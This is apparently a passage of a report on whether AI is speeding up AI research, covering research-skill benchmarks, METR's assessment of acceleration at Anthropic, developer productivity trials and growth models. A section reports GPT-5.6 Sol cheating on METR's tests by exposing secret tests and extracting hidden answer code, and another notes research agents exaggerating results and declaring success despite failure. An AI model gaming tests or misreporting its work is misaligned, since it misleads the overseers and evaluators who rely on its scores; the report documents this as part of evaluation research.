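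The experiments were also unlikely to show acceleration, because most ran for days or weeks with a frozen model. A better test would give an early agent and a late one the same budget to improve the same program, and repeat this over many generations to see whether the gain keeps growing.

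## Tests of how well AI does AI research

The programs that improved themselves kept whatever changes raised a score that people had chosen. But research requires someone to choose a question, design a test, write the code, run it and judge what the result means. An AI system that did four of these steps very well would still need people for the fifth.

A lot depends on whether the task has a fixed measure of success. If the task is to make a program faster without changing its output, a clock and a few checks are enough to grade any attempt. But a researcher trying to find out what controls a language model's personality has no such measure, and has to decide what would count as an answer.

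### Writing and running code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company runs on every model it releases. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can without breaking it, which a fixed set of checks confirms. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

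This is very rapid progress at one kind of work, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic's laboratory became 52 times as fast. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up in real training. Suppose the starting code takes 52 minutes and Claude's version takes one. If engineers had already cut the time to 13 minutes, Claude's version would be only 13 times as fast as theirs, and if they had cut it to 65 seconds, it would be about 8 per cent faster.

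AI companies have good reason to optimise their own training code, so that code is probably closer to the 65-second case. On the heavily optimised NanoGPT speedrun, Claude Opus 4.8 gained only about 1.5 per cent. Faster code also doesn't determine which model to train with it, or why.

Claude also does well at less clearly defined engineering work. Anthropic sorts its staff's coding sessions by difficulty and has another copy of Claude judge whether each one succeeded. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one session, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours, which Anthropic estimates would normally take two to three days. Nobody told Claude how to find the fault, but it had a clear goal and a clear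 sign of success, which was that the jobs stopped crashing.

### Designing experiments and reading the results

A researcher with poor ideas can still do well on most tests by coding quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested research ideas separately from coding skill in *TasteVal*. The model being tested described experiments in words and interpreted the results, while a coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, did the programming. They also recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent but designed their experiments without AI help. The eight tasks covered subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning existing models, and each attempt could use one chip for up to 40 hours.

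One test compares how much computing a model and the best human expert need to reach the same score on a task. If the expert takes 40 hours of chip time and the model takes 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models tested, at 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay.

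On small problems with a clear score, the best model now designs experiments at least as efficiently as the experts did. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. But their final scores relative to the experts', ignoring computing time, doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration. Recent models have improved mostly by reaching good results sooner. That is valuable to a company short of chips, but it doesn't help with problems the models can't solve at all.

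The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human attempts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A researcher who doesn't check for this variation will sometimes keep a change that scored well by luck, as Karpathy's agent did. Scores on TasteVal's tasks are unusually free of noise, so skipping the check probably does more harm on other tasks.

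Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model label 540 of the AI systems' submissions by originality. None contained a major component that was new to the literature, and neither did the experts' submissions. Most people and most of the better AI attempts combined published methods in a sensible way. The tasks evidently didn't require inventing anything, so they can't show whether people or AI systems would be better at it.

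Real research problems rarely come with a reliable score. On four of the tasks, the researchers told Claude Opus 5.0 that a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated, and the model's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts always had the score, so it's unclear how far their results would have fallen without it.

Whitfill and Wu couldn't determine from companies' spending whether AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by thinking harder. Opus 5.0 provides some evidence on this question, since it used its experiments more efficiently at higher reasoning settings. When the researchers also made it keep thinking while experiments ran, it began to write down predictions and rules for stopping a failing run. With this change, it was 1.38 times as efficient as at its ordinary maximum setting, at 53 per cent more total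 cost, though the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no gain. At best, thinking replaced some experiments, on tasks far smaller than those at a leading company.

### Choosing what to try

Research also involves many small choices about what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 moments from early 2026 sessions in which its researchers, working with Claude on open-ended investigations, had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared each model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent.

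The comparison is useful for tracking models over time, but it doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose moments where it knew the person had made a poor choice. On a separate set of 127 moments where the person's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

If those rates of 64 and 20 per cent held for research decisions in general, researchers would have to go off course in over two-thirds of their decisions for the model to give the better suggestion more than half the time. The model could still be useful as a second opinion if somebody could tell which suggestions to accept. Nobody carried out the model's suggestions, so the judge was comparing real events with hypothetical ones.

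*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested an earlier step, choosing which experiment to run. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing, working both alone and as a team of agents. Each time, they proposed five small experiments, estimated each one's chance of passing a threshold set in advance, and ranked them. A separate agent then tried to run every experiment, whatever its rank, and three models judged the results.

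Of the 415 proposals, the judges considered 194 sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. The models were less good at picking out their best ideas. Their top choice was the judges' favourite 38 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick. Taking the experiment they had written down first worked about as well. Their forecasts were no more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the proposals.

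Kanke tested every proposal, which was feasible because each experiment took less than an hour on one chip. A company could make up for weak ranking the same way, but not if each experiment needed a large training run. The study has no human comparison, so it doesn't show whether people would have ranked the proposals better, and a model made every judgment of quality. In earlier work that Kanke cites, expert reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than human ones, but the advantage disappeared when researchers carried the ideas out.

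### Whole projects without a score to chase

Agents might do each step well and still fail to finish a piece of research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answer. Some of the paper's authors, who had spent months on the same problem, then reviewed what the agent produced.

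One test used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about how language models' personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when data in tables no longer resembles the data a model learned from. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each paper, $3,000 for its own running costs, further credit for experiments, and internet access.

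The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nearly all the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the people running the study had to patch a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

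The reviewers judged both papers clear rejections, giving the persona paper a 2 and the detection paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They thought the agents' opening ideas were reasonable and much like the reviewers' own early ideas, but the agents did worse once those ideas ran into difficulties. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The detection agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of its remaining time on a paper reporting that none of them had worked.

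The agents could also get reviews from other AI systems, and their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance. These reviews identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at doing it. If so, companies could use its judgements to train AI to do better research. They add, however, that a reviewer that rejected two bad papers might reject good ones too.

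An earlier study had similar results with weaker models. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, set up six agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro to handle different stages of research, with Claude writing the code and the papers. The system attempted four machine learning projects, and three failed. The fourth produced a paper reporting a negative result about detecting attempts to get round a model's safety training. It was one of 48 papers accepted from 254 valid submissions at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

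The two studies sort their failures differently, but many are of the same kind.

| Failure | In Kirgis and colleagues' runs | In Trehan and Chopra's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak standards of evidence | Dropped hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data | Went on comparing methods when the baseline was 95 per cent below its published performance |
| Retreat to an easier problem | Stopped looking for a detector and argued that none could exist | Swapped the planned method for a simpler one when training was slow |
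| Losing track of the plan | Ignored rules on exploration time and paper length | Invented new settings in place of the planned ones |
| Poor sense of resources | Finished with over half the $3,000 unspent | Approved a plan that couldn't run within its limit of six hours on one chip |
| Poor response to bad results | Added caveats and carried on | Declared success despite clear failure |

Trehan and Chopra also found that their agents kept going back to outdated software familiar from their training data and that they lacked the practical knowledge that published papers leave out.

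The last row of the table may show some progress. Trehan and Chopra's agents exaggerated their findings, while the newer Opus 4.8 dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. But the studies used different models, software and instructions, so we can't tell what caused the difference.

Both samples are tiny. Kirgis and colleagues base their findings on five runs: two pilots, the two main runs, and a repeat of the detection project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. The repeat had most of the same faults, though this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had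 deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. No human team tried to answer the same questions in six days.

Trehan and Chopra's result is also hard to generalise, because people chose which four ideas to pursue, ended most of the failed experiments themselves and toned down the successful paper. One acceptance in four attempts therefore isn't a success rate for AI working alone.

Neither study is much like work inside an AI company, where a researcher can check on an agent after five hours, see that it has settled on a poor idea and redirect it. The company may also need less of this open-ended work than a conference paper requires. Anthropic argues that ideas as significant as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

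Anthropic's example of an open-ended project partly supports this. Anthropic gave agents the problem of getting a strong model to learn well from a weaker one. In about a week, two people had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the performance of the weak supervisor and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 per cent. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. Kirgis and colleagues class the project with the automatically scored tasks.

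If most of AI research can be put in this form, agents that can't write a good conference paper could still speed it up a great deal. People would still have to supply the problems and the scoring rules, and that work could become the bottleneck. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research.

### When the score depends on what counts as cheating

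Models can cheat on tests with automatic scoring, and this problem gets worse as they get better at finding loopholes. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, its early submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

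METR normally marks such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the time horizon in two other ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

How cheating is scored can greatly affect a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model tries ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, cheats on three and fails four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 43 per cent if those attempts are left out and 60 per cent if cheating counts as success. Tasks of this length are therefore within the model's 50 per cent time horizon only if cheating counts as success.

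None of the three ways of handling cheating gives an accurate estimate of a model's ability. Counting it as failure can underestimate that ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

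The highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every 131 days, that gap equals more than a year and a half of progress. The lowest estimate would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest is far beyond the range that METR trusts its tasks to measure.

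METR considers none of the figures reliable. It still concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark results shared by OpenAI that the model could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Cheating also depends on the task and the instructions. Jaffe and Sherburn found no cheating in the final submissions of the newest models they tested, which they attribute partly to careful prompts and task design. A laboratory that wanted AI to run its research would need to take the same care with every experiment.

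### People working with AI

Most AI research is still done by people with AI assistance, so tests of agents working alone miss much of what happens in practice. The best-known trial of AI assistance, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), is now mainly of historical interest. It studied 16 developers on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they usually used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

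The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20 per cent. The tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI. The slowdown is weak evidence about tools released since then. The lasting finding is that experienced people misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points and got its direction wrong.

From August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI cut task time by 18 per cent for developers from the first trial and by 4 per cent for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gains are probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One said he avoided submitting tasks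 that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also put off some developers. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. The most careful way of measuring the effect of AI tools therefore stopped working well just as the tools seemed to become more useful.

Surveys avoid this problem, but they again rely on unreliable self-assessments. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, how much AI increased the speed and value of their work. The median answer was a factor of 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on how METR worded the question.

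AI can speed up people's work more than it raises the value of that work, because people use it for things they wouldn't otherwise have done. Suppose a researcher spends a 40-hour week using AI to run an experiment and build a display of the results. Without AI, the experiment would have taken 40 hours and the display another 80, so she has worked three times as fast. But without AI she would have done only the experiment. If the display is worth a tenth as much as the experiment, AI has raised the value of her week's work by only 10 per cent.

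METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. Looking back, the typical respondent thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey's respondents and the trial's participants did different work, so both results could be right, but the trial is a good reason to doubt people's memories of how much AI helped them.

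METR (2026) used transcripts of seven of its technical staff working with a coding agent to estimate that the agent sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of about 1.5 to 13. METR treats this as a loose upper limit on the real gain because the estimate leaves out the work they did without the agent.

We can also learn little from the trials about work inside an AI company, where a researcher may spend days waiting for experiments and where the main risk is choosing the wrong one. Maintaining a familiar open-source project involves much less waiting and much less of that risk. METR would like AI companies to survey their own staff about how much value AI adds to their work, as well as how much it speeds them up. It suggests asking managers in particular, who may have a more realistic view of how much AI has added than the people using it.

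## Measurements of whether AI development is already speeding up

Trials with individual developers can't show whether a whole company is making faster progress. A more direct test is to compare how quickly the company's models improve now with how quickly they improved before AI did much of the work. METR did this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, using data that AI companies normally keep secret. It concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, but only part of the evidence is public.

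### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* came out on 5 November 2026, after METR's staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether a bottleneck was likely to stop it.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, staff numbers, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents. METR also saw internal surveys and interviewed about 15 key staff, though the interviews left out the most sensitive topics. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news report on the assessment, says the work occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic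 let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse the data.

In return, Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on the removed material. It admits that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. It also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

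Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

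### A steeper line on the benchmarks

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both indexes use item response theory, a method from exam marking that estimates each test's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from a single table of results. According to notes on Epoch AI by hugobowne, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the public and internal data, so scores on the two indexes aren't directly comparable.

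Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Drawing also on the hidden evidence, METR judges that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the METR staff on the project agreed, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

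METR's estimate depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic has been able to test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 in the technical documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

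In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi points out that the public models alone would fit a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with progress otherwise at its old rate. The internal models kept gaining after the jump, which suggests that the rate itself has risen. The distinction matters because Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model predicts a jump followed by a return to the old rate.

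METR tried other methods of analysis, and its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 accounts for random error within one method, but not for uncertainty about which method is best.

The estimate depends partly on which companies are included, and it falls to 1.4 when the comparison covers models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have understated its progress, making the recent change look too large. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case its own record could be the better guide.

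Acceleration here is the new rate of improvement divided by the old one, so an error in the old rate matters as much as an error in the new one. Suppose Anthropic's scores now rise by 19 points a year. If they used to rise by 10 points a year, the acceleration is 1.9, but if they used to rise by 13.6, it is only 1.4, even with the same scores after October 2025. METR lists unusually slow growth between 2023 and 2025 among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration.

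AECI also measures only what its benchmarks can test. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned progress on messier tasks may not have accelerated in the same way. AI companies train their models heavily on work with checkable answers, so one would expect scores on that work to rise first.

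The index could also be too low. METR says that growth in AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects and that some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months. If they have, an average over the whole year would understate the current acceleration.

### Why METR gives AI most of the credit

Anthropic trained its models with more and more compute throughout the period. Steady growth in compute helps produce a steady rise in scores, but to make scores rise faster, compute would have had to start growing faster too. METR saw the company's compute records and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

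The public summary of this finding refers to training compute, not to compute used for experiments or for running AI agents. Those inputs also affect how quickly researchers find better algorithms. A company could speed up research by moving chips into experiments, even if its final training runs kept growing at the same rate.

METR also considered whether more hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could explain the acceleration. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thought these might have started it but couldn't explain why it had lasted. A large purchase of data, for example, would improve the models trained on it, but the company would have to keep finding similar gains for later models to keep improving at the faster rate.

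METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. METR calls the guess substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure.

Public data give a reason for caution, because they show that a lasting acceleration can come from a breakthrough that keeps producing gains. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence that three of them, including the ECI, had accelerated. It linked the change to reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. In a separate estimate, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. A new way of training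 seems to have caused this acceleration at a time when AI did much less of the research, and the faster pace has lasted for more than two years. This doesn't show that METR is wrong about Anthropic, since METR saw much more than test scores.

Research at Anthropic is also far from fully automated. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

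METR also looked for bottlenecks, and saw no sign that limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the different bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding is still some evidence against the claim that a shortage of experiments must soon hold AI researchers back, since people with access to the company's compute records should have had a good chance of noticing a severe shortage in October.

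### What Anthropic had said before

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures the company plans to take as its models improve, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and the change plausibly comes from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

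In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but not because of the evidence in the report. It thought the staff survey Anthropic relied on was weak evidence about the risk, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. More importantly, the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating any of it.

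By August, Anthropic was describing a clear effect. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company's next risk report said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, but also said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's early indicators pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that calling the speed-up roughly two would have told readers more than calling it less than two.

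METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

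According to Zvi, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, but still did not find a sustained doubling. By early November, the company had said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks METR's results show that Anthropic had already crossed it.

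Much of this disagreement is about small differences between uncertain numbers. An estimate of 1.7 with a wide margin of error doesn't contradict one of 1.97, and neither rules out a true value of 2. The figures also measure slightly different things. The August report estimated how much AI was speeding up research, while AECI measures how fast the models improve for any reason. If AI is responsible for only 80 per cent of the acceleration, its effect is smaller than the total acceleration.

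### Code, tasks and staff opinions

Most other figures that companies publish are easier to collect than measurements of capability growth, but they are weaker evidence of the pace of progress. The most familiar is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. This is a large change in how its engineers work, but it doesn't measure how much faster they work, because someone who used to spend an hour typing a program may now spend that hour describing it and checking the result.

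The amount of code is more informative. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) used several standard economic models to estimate what this implies about a researcher's whole output, assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before. In all of them, coding agents alone more than doubled effective output. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that only Claude has checked his mathematics.

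Any estimate of speedup based on the amount of code merged depends heavily on the assumption about the code's quality. Suppose a project takes five days of coding and five days of reading, planning and waiting for results. If AI makes the coding instant and changes nothing else, a researcher can finish two projects in the time one used to take. To merge eight times as much code in that time, she must also write four times as much for each project. The extra code might add valuable experiments, but it might also be repetitive code that she would once have kept short, or displays she would not have bothered to build.

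In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. The index is a better measure of what AI does in research than a count of code, and a rise this large in six months is unlikely to be only noise. But Anthropic used its own models as raters, and they may overrate work that resembles their own.

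Even a perfectly accurate index would measure Claude's share of the work, not how much faster research is going. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly, and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. It could be smaller if Claude leads many tasks that nobody would have done without it.

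OpenAI's main indicator, the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference, rose a hundredfold, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less. The rise suggests that OpenAI found its coding agents worth the compute, but the indicator measures an input to research, not what the agents achieved. Any chips moved from experiments to agents were also no longer available for testing ideas.

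The largest reported productivity gains come from staff's own estimates. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express notes that this was double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't produce an equal gain for the company. METR's own controlled trial had found that developers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

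It's also unclear what the employees thought they were estimating. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses an earlier figure of 4. Taken literally, that figure means Anthropic would do equally well without any AI assistance if its technical staff could fit four hours of work into every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research thinks an effect that large is very unlikely. But an engineer could also honestly report a 4 after finishing a coding task in a quarter of the usual time, which is a much weaker claim.

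### How large the uplift would have to be

Cotra approaches the question from the other end, by working out how much AI would have to help researchers to double Anthropic's overall progress.

Cotra first separates the contribution of software from that of training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while compute still contributes one, software must contribute three, so software progress must become three times as fast. If software used to contribute two units out of three, the total doubles to six and software must contribute five, which is 2.5 times as much as before. Cotra allows for a software speedup of 2 to 3 times, partly because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.

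Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally, so progress rises with the square root of each. If compute grows only at its usual rate, making software progress three times as fast takes nine times as much labour, and making it twice as fast takes four times as much. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so holding the new pace takes more labour. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is 10 times, though she says the true number could be much higher or lower.

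She notes that this is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report. The agreement is weak evidence, because the polls are unreliable and slightly different assumptions could easily have given her 5 or 20. Her calculation is more useful for checking other claims. If AI had made Anthropic's researchers only twice as productive, it would be hard to explain how it could also have doubled the company's overall progress.

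Whitfill and Wu estimated whether labour can replace experiments. In their pessimistic version, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments, so making researchers more productive could not double progress on its own. If AI really did double progress, that would be evidence against this version, unless AI had also found ways to run more useful experiments on the same chips.

### Public scores and OpenAI's own tasks

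Outside Anthropic, the best-known trend shows little sign of a recent change. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, the best public ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. If the whole industry had doubled its pace in October 2025, the score should have risen by closer to 28 points between those two releases, rather than 17.

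The two trends can both be right. Anthropic's internal models are ahead of those in the public index, so an acceleration inside the company would show up later in public scores. The public trend also tracks only the leading company at any given time. A company that is catching up can improve much faster than before while the leading score rises at its usual rate. If catching up explains part of Anthropic's acceleration, some of that acceleration could fade once the company is in front and has fewer of its rivals' methods to learn from.

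In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. This is consistent with either a speed-up in AI development or a continuation of the old trend, which would also have produced rapid improvement.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam doubts that benchmark trends of either kind describe real work. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI in their own companies. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's time horizon or the AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of rapid AI progress, would predict. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because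 those are the ones a machine can grade.

Naam's data bear on the weakest part of METR's assessment, which is how far progress on well-specified tasks carries over to the rest of research. If models improved twice as fast at gradable tasks but only a little at messy ones, people would still have to do the messy work, which would take up a growing share of the total time. But Naam's comparison covers only a few months at OpenAI, where researchers may hand harder tasks to newer models, which would hold down the success rate even as the models got better. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published its records in the same detail. METR's assessment and Naam's analysis therefore describe different companies and different kinds of work, so neither directly refutes the other.

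### Why a doubled pace may not sustain itself

A pace that has doubled could stay at the new level or fall back towards the old one. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if the pace would keep rising even if staff, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing, and at Anthropic they were all growing.

The Jones-based growth equation shows how a doubling in the pace of progress could fade. Suppose that, without any help from AI, research effort and efficiency both triple every year, so the returns to research are 1, and that λ is 0.5, so four times the effort produces twice the pace. If AI then makes all research effort four times as productive but doesn't improve any further, efficiency at first grows twice as fast as before. But faster progress uses up ideas faster, and the pace falls back. The last column of the table shows how large the uplift from AI would have to become to keep the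 pace doubled.

| Years after the uplift | Pace if AI's uplift stays at 4 | Uplift needed to hold the doubled pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 times the old pace | 4 |
| 1 | 1.4 times | 12 |
| 2 | 1.2 times | 36 |
| 3 | 1.1 times | 108 |

In this example, the uplift from AI has to triple every year just to hold progress at the higher rate, and has to grow faster still for progress to keep accelerating. This assumes that the company's other inputs also continue to triple each year. If they stopped growing, AI would have to replace their contribution as well, and the uplift would need to rise ninefold each year to hold the doubled pace. The loop can therefore be strong enough to double the rate of progress and still be below the threshold for sustaining itself, which, on Cunningham and colleagues' figures, is a 15 per cent rise in research productivity for each extra ECI point.

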